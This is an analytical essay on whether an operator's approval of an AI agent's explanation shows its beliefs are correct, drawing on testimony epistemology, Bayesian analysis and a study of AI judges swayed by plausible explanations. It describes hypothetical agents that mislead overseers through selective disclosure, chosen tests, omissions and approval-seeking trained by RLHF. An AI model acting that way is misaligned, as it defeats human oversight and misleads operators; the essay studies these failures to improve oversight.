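# Whether a human's acceptance of an explanation shows that an agent's beliefs are correct

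## The step from an accepted explanation to a correct belief

People who oversee AI systems often have no better way to judge a claim or an action than to ask the system for its reasons. If the reasons persuade them, they approve. They may then infer that the system's beliefs are correct, since it gave a good account and a competent person accepted it. Two lines of research bear on this inference. Philosophers have long studied when a speaker's word justifies a hearer's belief, and researchers in explainable AI have studied whether the reasons a system gives are the ones that led to its claims and actions.

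Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, maintains a company's software. It writes a patch, a small change to a running program, and tells the engineer in charge that the patch is safe because the program validates every input. Validating an input means checking that it has the expected form before using it, so that an attacker cannot insert a command where the program expects a name or a date. The engineer accepts the explanation and lets the patch go live. What has she learned about the agent's beliefs?

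### The terms, applied to the patch

The engineer is the *operator*, the human who receives the explanation and decides whether to accept it. *Acceptance* is her decision to treat the explanation and its claim as right, whether by approving it, rating it highly or acting on it. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) uses "accepting an assertion" to mean accepting it as true, and so believing it outright. An operator who approves the patch only because it is late on a Friday has accepted it in the wider sense but not the narrower one. The wider sense is the useful one because an approval is what a log or a training process can record.

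In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He distinguishes it from a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The agent's sentence about validation could be either. Miller also notes that the two parties may want different things. The operator wants to understand the decision, while the explainer may want her trust, and a less likely but more convincing explanation can sometimes gain more of it.

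The agent's *belief state* is what it internally represents as true or likely. One can model it as probabilities over the ways the world might be. For example, the agent might assign 0.7 to the program validating every input first and 0.3 to some input getting past. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, but this approach requires only that something inside the agent plays the role of a belief state. A *correct belief* matches the facts or, if it is a probability, puts most weight on what is true. If the program does validate every input first, the agent's 0.7 is correct, even though the agent is still far from certain.

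Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an agent by the relations between what it states, what it believes and what is so:

- *Truthful*: for every S, if the agent states S, then S is true.
- *Honest*: for every S, if the agent states S, then it believes S.
- *Undeluded*: for every S, if the agent believes S, then S is true.

The answer "The program validates every input first" is truthful if the program does so and honest if the agent believes it does, so the answer can be either one without the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer, for an agent that assigns probabilities, as one that reports the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. Under this definition, an agent can honestly give the answer without qualification whether it assigns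 the claim a probability of 0.7 or 0.51, and the operator hears the same sentence in both cases.

An explanation is *faithful* if it states the considerations that produced the answer, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its audience. Suppose the agent called the patch safe because the automated tests passed, and added the sentence about validation because reviewers like to see one. The sentence may be true, and the agent may believe it, but it is unfaithful as an account of the agent's reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) likewise infers from a definition by Camburu that a plausible and objectively correct explanation can misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion in a different way. Faithfulness does not guarantee correctness either, since a model can get the answer wrong and faithfully report the reasoning that led it there (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, *From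 Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an interpretation as plausible if it convinces people of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. An operator's acceptance is a response to how an explanation strikes her, so it is most directly evidence that the explanation is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a court that sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

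### The inference and its premises

With these terms, the operator's reasoning about the patch comes out as follows:

1. The operator accepts mostly when the claim and its reasons are true.
2. The agent believes what it says.
3. Therefore the agent's belief is probably correct.

In the familiar argument about testimony, a hearer uses what she knows about a speaker to form a belief about the world. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* presents it, she reasons from the fact that someone is telling her something and the fact that such people have generally been reliable on such matters. The operator reasons in the opposite direction, from her own verdict on the facts to a conclusion about the agent, so premise 1 depends on her judgment of the facts in a way that arguments from testimony ordinarily do not.

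Ordinary hearers follow something closer to the default rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on testimony: in normal conditions, it is correct to accept an assertion unless one has a special reason to object. This is sensible when one asks a stranger for directions, but an operator who applies it to the patch will accept any explanation, true or false, that doesn't look odd to her. Her acceptance then shows little more than that she noticed nothing odd. How much it should change anyone's confidence in the explanation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which she accepts true claims divided by the rate at which she accepts false ones.

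Premise 2 concerns the agent and is independent of premise 1. If both hold for a statement S, then S is true and the agent believes it, so that belief is correct. The agent could still be deluded, because being undeluded requires all its beliefs to be correct, including those it never mentioned. The operator who accepts the sentence about validation has learned nothing about what the agent believes about the database.

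In practice both premises will have exceptions, and the exceptions can add up. If 90 percent of the explanations the operator accepts are true, and the agent believes 90 percent of all the explanations the operator accepts, then at least 80 percent are both true and believed, because the exceptions cover at most 20 percent. If both figures are 70 percent, the minimum drops to 40 percent, so each premise can hold for most accepted explanations without ensuring that most are both true and believed.

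An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the agent writes that the program validates every field on the order form. This is true and the agent believes it, but the agent has also noticed that file uploads skip the check and doesn't say so. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) argues that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by being less informative than the exchange requires. It borrows an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay, in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she had a date with him the night before. The paper proposes a broader definition, on which an honest act gives the other party objective reasons for trust. The narrower definition, reporting what one believes, is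 easier to apply to a single sentence, but under it premise 2 has to cover what the operator will take the explanation to convey as well as its words.

Developers commonly train language models partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by how much raters would probably like them. They then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce higher-scoring answers. The facts affect the scores only through the raters' choices, so an explanation of the patch scores well if people like those raters would have liked it. Evans and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that could make models more truthful, which it could do provided that the raters can recognise truth and reward it.

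An agent with this history needs a further premise:

4. Premises 1 and 2 still hold after training has rewarded the agent for acceptance.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual argument for trusting strangers rests partly on the claim that speakers only occasionally stand to gain from saying something false. This claim doesn't hold for an agent trained on approval, because the training rewards whatever the operator accepts. Such training could undermine premise 1 by making false explanations sound better, and premise 2 by making the agent express the operator's opinions instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to label code from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict is right, the agent may learn to predict either which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. Researchers call an agent that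 learns the latter a human simulator.

### Eight cases

The possible outcomes differ in whether the patch is safe, whether the agent believes it is safe or unsafe, and whether the operator accepts the explanation. In every row below, the agent tells the operator that the patch is safe.

| The patch is | The agent believes it is | The operator | The agent's belief is | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
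| safe | safe | accepts | correct | The inference succeeds |
| safe | safe | rejects | correct | The operator turns down a sound patch |
| safe | unsafe | accepts | wrong | The agent misstates its view and says something true |
| safe | unsafe | rejects | wrong | The operator turns down a sound patch that the agent also thought bad |
| unsafe | safe | accepts | wrong | An honest mistake gets through |
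| unsafe | safe | rejects | wrong | The operator catches an honest mistake |
| unsafe | unsafe | accepts | correct | The agent knowingly misleads the operator |
| unsafe | unsafe | rejects | correct | The operator catches a claim that the agent did not believe |

Whether the belief is correct depends only on the patch and the agent, so neither acceptance nor rejection by the operator settles the question. Her verdict can be evidence about the belief only if it tends to match the facts and the agent's words tend to match its beliefs. The table also omits the case where the agent has no view on the patch but produces the sentence anyway.

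An operator can accept a true explanation from an agent whose own belief is false. Suppose an agent submits a safe patch but believes it is unsafe, because it has misread a function and concluded that uploads skip validation. It tells the operator that the program validates every input, because explanations of that kind have been accepted before. The program does validate every input, so the patch runs for months without problems and every later check confirms what the operator accepted. The agent's belief is still wrong, and it may well act on that belief in another task where nobody asks it to explain.

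*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* to show that an untruthful statement can be true. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding with his cousins, but tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and they arrest him. The interrogators accepted a true statement, but they would have been wrong to conclude that Ibbieta had known where Gris was.

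Ibbieta says something true by bad luck, but a speaker can also say true things she doesn't believe as a matter of policy. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism on faith, admits that the evidence is against her, and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. According to Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words Testimony as a Source of Knowledge by Jennifer Lackey*, Lackey holds that the students come to know this, although Stella is an unreliable believer. Carter and Nickel report the objection that someone further back in the chain, from whom Stella got the claim, did know it. The objection concerns how knowledge passes from one person to another. It doesn't support premise 2, because students who inferred that Stella believes in evolution would be mistaken.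 Similarly, an agent might copy its sentence about validation from a comment that the program's developers left in the code. The operator would then get a true statement because the developers knew it was true, whatever the agent believed.

Now suppose that uploads do skip validation, and the agent knows this but tells the operator that the program validates every input. She accepts the explanation. The agent's belief about uploads is correct, so the conclusion that its belief is correct is literally true. But she will take that conclusion to mean that the agent correctly believes the patch is safe, when the patch is not safe and the agent does not believe it is.

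*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, in which a system states what it believes to be false, from incompetence, in which it states a falsehood that it assesses to be true. The operator cannot tell the two apart by reading the explanation, because the sentence, her acceptance of it and the later break-in are the same in both cases. The remedies differ, though, because a mistaken agent needs better information or a better understanding of the program, while an agent that knew about the uploads needs neither.

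Honest mistakes also differ in kind, as Friedl and colleagues show with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and passes on a call that happens to be wrong, though nobody in his position could have done better. The other has linesmen who never err, but he thinks they have taken bribes, so he discounts their accurate report and disallows a good goal. Both referees say what they believe. An agent misled by one stale line of documentation resembles the first referee and will probably be right about the next patch. An agent that misunderstands how the program works resembles the second and will bring the same misunderstanding to the next patch.

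Evans and colleagues use the term "strategic delusion" for a loophole in tests for honesty. If a false statement earns reward and the agent must also believe what it states, the agent can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. This turns a knowing falsehood into an honest mistake, but the operator is as badly off as before.

### A safe patch for the wrong reason

The agent's message contains two claims, which the table treats as one: that the patch is safe, and that the program validates every input first. Suppose the agent believes both, and the patch is safe, but some inputs escape validation. The patch is safe because the patched code can only read the database, so a malicious command hidden in an input does no harm. The operator accepts the explanation. The agent's conclusion is correct but its reason is false, so premise 1 has to cover the claim *and its reasons*.

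The error does no harm in this patch, but the next patch gives the code permission to write to the database. The agent again concludes that the patch is safe because the program validates every input first. The operator has already accepted this explanation once and seen the patch cause no problems, so she is less inclined to investigate, and this time the smuggled command writes to the database.

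*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes the same pattern in a real medical model, which predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model was highly accurate on test cases, yet it had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients probably did better because they typically receive prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would therefore be likely to badly underestimate the risk to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. Doctors could see the mistake because the model displayed each factor's contribution separately, and an expert could remove it by setting the weight for asthma to zero. Prose explanations don't show a model's workings in this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a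 persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide this kind of spurious correlation. From months without an incident, the operator would learn that the first patch was safe. To find out whether the agent was right about why, she would have to send the program a malformed input and see whether it got through.

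## How much evidence an acceptance gives

Premise 1, that the operator accepts mostly when the claim and its reasons are true, depends on her judgment and on what share of the explanations she receives are true. If the agent moves to harder work and more of its explanations are false, the share of her accepted explanations that are true can fall from nine in ten one month to one in three the next, even if her skill stays the same.

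### Bayes' rule applied to acceptance

Write T for the case where the claim and its reasons are true, F for the case where they are not, and A for the operator's acceptance. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each case once she has accepted:

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) ÷ P(A)

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) ÷ P(A)

Here P(A | T) is the share of true explanations that she accepts, and P(A | F) is the share of false ones. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A) and leaves

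P(T | A) ÷ P(F | A) = (P(T) ÷ P(F)) × (P(A | T) ÷ P(A | F))

The odds after acceptance are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of claims that are true before anyone judges them. Milgrom (1981), who starts from the same form of the rule in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Approval from an operator who approves everything is neutral because its likelihood ratio is 1.

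Suppose the operator accepts 90 percent of true explanations and 20 percent of false ones. That is fairly good judgment, and it gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If two thirds of the agent's explanations are true, her acceptance raises the odds that an explanation is true from 2:1 to 9:1, so 90 percent of what she accepts is true. Suppose the agent then moves to a part of the program that it understands badly, where only one explanation in ten is true. Out of 1,000 explanations, she accepts 90 of the 100 true ones and 180 of the 900 false ones, so two thirds of what she accepts is false. If only 2 percent of the explanations were true, she would accept 18 true ones and 196 false ones.

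If one in ten explanations is true, her acceptance would need a likelihood ratio of 81 to raise the chance of truth to 90 percent. If she still accepted 90 percent of true explanations, she could accept only about 1 percent of false ones. A second reviewer with the original rates would help if the two made their mistakes independently. Their likelihood ratios would then multiply to about 20, and acceptance by both would mean a 69 percent chance of truth. But the same well-written paragraph could mislead both reviewers, and then the second acceptance would add little.

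The base rate for premise 1 is also lower than it looks, because premise 1 covers the agent's reasons as well as its claim. If 80 percent of an agent's patches are safe, but it gives the right reason for only half of the safe ones, the base rate is 40 percent.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

The likelihood ratio depends both on how well the operator tells true explanations from false ones and on how readily she accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models that must decide when to act, and describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the operator's case, the evidence is how convincing an explanation seems to her. True explanations seem more convincing on average, but some false ones exceed her threshold and some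 true ones fall below it.

Let H be the share of true explanations that she accepts (the hit rate) and FA the share of false ones (the false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z of 50 percent is 0, z of 84 percent is about 1, and z of 16 percent is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average true explanation and the average false one, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is her cutoff for accepting an explanation, measured from the midpoint between those averages. It is positive if she is hard to convince and negative if she accepts readily. These formulas assume that the standard deviation is the same for true and false explanations.

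The operator who accepts 90 percent of true explanations and 20 percent of false ones has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. She can quickly change her threshold, which c measures, without reading any more carefully. In the table, her d′ stays fixed and only c changes. The rejection ratio is her rejection rate for false explanations divided by her rejection rate for true ones.

| Threshold c | True explanations accepted | False explanations accepted | Acceptance ratio | Rejection ratio | True share of what she accepts, at a base rate of 10% |
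|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 48% | 2.1 | 27 | 19% |
| −0.22 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 8 | 33% |
| +1 | 52% | 2% | 27 | 2.1 | 75% |

An easy-going operator's acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation is true, but if she objects, something is probably wrong. The strict operator's acceptance is much stronger evidence, but she also rejects nearly half of the sound explanations. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) describes the same trade-off in vision experiments, where a stricter criterion reduces both false alarms and hits. No threshold helps an operator whose d′ is zero, because she accepts true and false explanations at the same rate wherever she sets it. If an operator finds false explanations *more* convincing than true ones, her d′ is negative and her acceptance is evidence against the claim.

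A single accuracy score does not show why a judge's accuracy changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge may have become better at seeing the difference or just more suspicious. Comparing judges at the thresholds they already use can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that the judge with the higher reported sensitivity can be strictly worse.

### Fourteen model judges

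Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how an explanation affects discrimination and the threshold. The judges were 14 AI models, not people. All of them could read images as well as text, and eight were open-source and six proprietary. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, and the upper two ratings counted as acceptance. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the proposed answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong.

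The image, question and answer stayed fixed while the explanation varied:

- *None*: the judge saw only the answer.
- *Plain*: a model, GPT-5.4 mini, looked at the image and wrote 80 to 100 words on why the answer was right.
- *Reasoning trace*: the judge saw the reasoning that the same model had produced along with the answer.
- *Persuasive*: the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.
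- *Vacuous*: the judge saw generic text in the style of an explanation, with no detail specific to the question.
- *Mismatched*: the judge saw a reasoning trace that belonged to another question in the same field.

For a chart of GDP per capita, the plain explanation was that Ethiopia came second lowest because its line ended just above Pakistan's. The vacuous text referred to spatial arrangement and salient features without naming any, and the mismatched one was about Tajikistan's share of a disease burden.

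| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Acceptance ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Plain | 70.3% | 87.4% | 1.24 | 2.36 |
| Reasoning trace | 71.4% | 88.3% | 1.24 | 2.44 |
| Persuasive | 70.1% | 87.4% | 1.25 | 2.37 |
| Vacuous | 54.5% | 74.9% | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| Mismatched | 25.5% | 46.0% | 1.80 | 1.38 |

The percentages are averages over the 14 judges, and each ratio divides one average by another, so a ratio may not describe any single judge. Without explanations, for example, the acceptance ratio was 2.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.18 for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B. With plain explanations, Gemini's ratio rose to 2.76 and Qwen's fell to 1.05, close to the neutral value of 1.

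Going by the averages, acceptance was weak evidence even without an explanation. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, acceptance raises the chance that it is right to 57 percent without an explanation and to only 55 percent with a plain one. Plain explanations made rejection more informative, raising the chance that a rejected answer was wrong from 65 to 70 percent. The operator's table shows the same pattern when the threshold falls and discrimination stays the same. Cai and colleagues found that plain explanations lowered the threshold, c, by 0.39 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and that 12 of the 14 judges moved towards acceptance. Mean discrimination, d′, rose by 0.04, with an interval from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest gain or loss in discrimination is possible, but the fall in threshold is clear.

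The controls help to explain the shift. Vacuous text raised the threshold slightly, by 0.08, while mismatched explanations raised it by 0.95 and moved all 14 judges towards rejection. So the judges didn't simply relax whenever they saw a paragraph of reasoning, and they noticed whether an explanation supported the particular answer. A plain explanation supports its answer whether or not the answer fits the image, so noticing this didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance was better evidence with mismatched explanations than in any other condition, with a ratio of 1.80, because the judges turned down most answers, including 54 percent of the right ones.

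Plausible explanations also changed confident judgments. When a judge saw no explanation, it called some wrong answers definitely incorrect. With a plausible explanation, it accepted between 36 and 39 percent of those answers and called 23 percent definitely correct. Some of this change is noise from asking twice. The vacuous text gives a measure of that noise, since with it the judge accepted 10 percent of the same answers and called 7 percent definitely correct.

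Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain explanation. Three models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Persuasive explanations raised acceptance of deliberately wrong answers from about 16 to 23 percent even on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93 percent of the time.

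The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent, because they accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that did not become more accepting. Gemini's threshold rose by about 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, persuasive or vacuous, so the content seems to have made no difference. Luna's discrimination improved by 0.50 with plain explanations, but even vacuous text improved it by 0.29. But on a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, Luna did accept more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

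Cai and colleagues then tried five remedies on ten of the judges, adding one sentence to the instructions for each remedy. With persuasive explanations and no remedy, these judges accepted 75.6 percent of wrong answers, against 59.8 percent with no explanation. Telling them to be conservative lowered the figure to 69.6 percent, and telling them to work out their own answer first lowered it to 72.5 percent. Warning that the explanation might bias them, warning that it might be persuasive, and asking them to summarise it left the figure at about 75 percent. The conservative instruction worked mostly by moving the judges' threshold for accepting an answer back up. Gemma 3-12B, which responded to it most, rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 15 points more of the right ones.

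The exact sizes are uncertain. A majority of the four people who checked a sample of the questions agreed with 93 percent of the answers marked correct, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been right. The proprietary judges also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. When six of the open-source judges reasoned before giving their verdict, plain explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers, though by a little less. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation were merged into one piece of text, which is how an agent's message normally arrives. *Beyond Accuracy* predicts the opposite shift for long records of an agent's work, on the theory that more steps give an overseer more to doubt. Neither the finding nor the prediction is about human operators, and only experiments on people can determine their thresholds.

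### When the speaker chooses what to show

In that experiment, the judge could always see the image. An operator often sees only the evidence the agent gives her, and an agent seeking acceptance can then greatly improve its chances without saying anything false.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much evidence an acceptance gives, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

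Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows exactly how he designed the investigation and that half of the people she convicts are innocent.

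The figure of three sevenths follows from Bayes' rule. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and the judge needs at least even odds to convict, so an incriminating report must have a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3. Every guilty defendant gets such a report, so the judge will convict on it only if at most three sevenths of innocent defendants get one too. The prosecutor chooses that maximum because it gives him the most convictions.

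An agent could choose software tests so that its truthful reports don't make an operator's decisions any more accurate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patches are safe, and that the agent picks tests which all the safe patches and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. It reports every result truthfully. An operator who accepts any patch with at least an even chance of being safe approves 60 patches, half of them unsafe, and rejects 40, all unsafe. She decides correctly on 70 of the 100, the same number as if she had rejected every patch without reading the reports.

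The listener can protect herself by requiring stronger evidence. If she accepts a claim only when its probability of being true is at least t, and the base rate p is lower than t, the speaker can win acceptance for at most a share p ÷ t of claims. With a base rate of 30 percent, as in the prosecutor example, that maximum is 60 percent when t is 50 percent and 33 percent when t is 90 percent. In the second case, only one accepted claim in ten is false.

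Someone who sees only the operator's approval rate can infer little from it. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best strategy, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, so 20 percent of all defendants were guilty. But with the same conviction rate, up to 70 percent could have been guilty, if everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were. An auditor who knows only that an operator approves 40 percent of an agent's patches faces the same range.

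The prosecutor's result rests on two strong assumptions. The speaker must commit in advance to a rule for what it will disclose and keep to it, and the listener must know the rule and the base rate and apply Bayes' rule correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that relaxing the commitment to let the speaker conceal results does not change the outcomes, provided that whatever it does report is verifiable. They also show that no other form of communication between the same parties would benefit the speaker more. So 60 percent is the highest acceptance rate the speaker can get from a rational listener who knows the base rate. A listener who lowers their threshold after reading a plausible paragraph may accept more often.

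*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a speaker who is only partly committed to an official report. The speaker sometimes replaces the report with whatever message it prefers, and the listener can't tell when this has happened. In the prosecutor example, he could replace up to three sevenths of the reports and still win convictions in 60 percent of cases, by making the official investigation more accurate. Beyond that point, even a perfect investigation would not convince the judge, and she would acquit everyone.

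### Talk that costs nothing and facts that a listener can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to send and nothing forces it to be true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a speaker who sends such a message to a less-informed listener, whose action then affects them both. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) call it the seminal analysis of advice from a biased expert. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

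To see why, suppose the agent knows how safe a patch is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The operator wants to give the patch exactly as much trust as it deserves, and the agent wants her to give it 0.1 more. She can't take a precise figure at face value, because the agent would add 0.1. But the agent can credibly tell her whether the safety is above or below 0.3. Her best guess is 0.15 if she hears "below" and 0.65 if she hears "above". An agent whose patch is exactly 0.3 safe would like her to guess 0.4, which is equally far from those two guesses, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Agents with safer patches prefer to say "above" and those with less safe patches prefer "below", so each tells the truth. If the agent wanted 0.25 more trust than the patch deserved, no dividing line would make its messages credible, and they would give her no information.

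An agent that wants approval regardless of the facts would use any wording that won acceptance for safe and unsafe patches alike. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, meaning that acceptance gives no evidence that a patch is safe. If only 30 percent of patches were safe, a rational operator would reject them all. The prosecutor starts from the same 30 percent but wins convictions in 60 percent of cases, because the law requires him to report his findings truthfully. A speaker who only wants to be believed can therefore still gain from being unable to lie.

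If a listener can check what a speaker tells her, she can also learn from what he leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a merchant who sells closed boxes that could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. He may be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says that a box holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, she should assume that the box is empty. Since he knows she will reason this way, he does best to state the true number. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misreport them. If the buyer treats every omission as bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", the salesman's best strategy is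 to disclose everything.

This could have helped the operator whose agent described the validation on the order form but left out what it knew about file uploads. A sceptical operator would take the silence about uploads to mean that the program doesn't validate them. But Milgrom's argument requires that the listener can tell when the speaker is withholding something. Suppose that uploads have a 50 percent chance of a flaw, and that the agent checks them 60 percent of the time and mentions them only if it has checked and found no flaw. When it says nothing, the chance of a flaw is 71 percent. If the operator knew that the agent always checked, the chance would be 100 percent.

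The listener's attention is limited too. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he showed her. An agent that has tested a patch in forty ways and describes three of them is in the salesman's position. An operator who reads the three as typical will overestimate the patch.

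### Which assumptions fit an agent

An agent's free-text explanation is close to cheap talk, because the agent can write that it validated its work just as easily whether or not it did. How much an operator can learn from such an explanation depends on how far the agent's interests differ from the operator's, and an agent that was rewarded for acceptance in training may come to resemble the prosecutor.

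The assumption of commitment fits better when the operator's own systems run the tests and send her the results. The agent then can't alter a result, but if it chose the tests, she can still end up with 60 approvals, half of them mistaken, as in the prosecutor example. Training also loosely commits an agent, because it sets the agent's habits before any particular patch. The operator benefits only if she knows those habits, for example from a record of past explanations that someone later checked against the facts.

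*Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that it might be the wrong framework, because the people who build an AI choose its rewards and can penalise it heavily for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting the AI to report truthfully, which the model assumes. But someone has to notice an omission to penalise it, and Milgrom's result depends on the same condition. Charlie Steiner suggested another problem, that an AI's messages might make the listener do something other than update by Bayes' rule. The AI judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment seem to be an example, since explanations made them accept more answers without clearly helping them tell right answers from wrong.

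Verifiable disclosure fits best when the agent makes specific statements about the program. "The function checks the file type before saving" is like a claim about the number of apples in a box, because the operator can look it up or test it. "This patch is safe" is closer to Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. If a log shows which files the agent opened, the operator also knows whether it looked at the upload code, and so how to interpret its silence about that code.

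The operator has no comparable test for a statement about what the agent believes, such as "I believe the program validates every input". Even after she has checked every fact in the explanation, she has only the agent's word for premise 2.

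## What makes an explanation convincing

An operator who cannot test every statement in an explanation has to judge it partly by qualities such as its simplicity or its fit with what she already believes. Such a quality helps her tell true explanations from false ones only if it is more common in the true ones. Psychologists have measured how strongly several of these qualities influence people, and philosophers disagree about whether they are evidence of truth.

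### Simplicity

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two other diseases each always caused a different one, and the participants learned of no other causes. When they had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

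In a second experiment, each of 144 students saw how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both of the other two, so that explanation is about ten times as probable as the single disease. Even so, 39 percent of the students chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, the students as a group adjusted to the frequencies about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but as if they had started from odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler explanation. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 69 percent of students who correctly worked out a joint probability on the next page were not significantly more likely to have chosen the two diseases.

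Choosing an explanation may also have changed what people remembered of the evidence. In a third experiment, 108 participants watched a series of aliens take a test for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. About 7 percent of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, people who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average, and the others estimated it at 8 percent. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable, the averages were 29 and 10 percent. The groups were small, and only the first difference was statistically significant by itself.

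The preference nearly disappeared when Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases. When 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others, 61 percent of participants chose the single disease if they had to work out the 73 themselves, but only 17 percent did if they were given it. An operator hardly ever has such a figure for the explanations an agent gives her.

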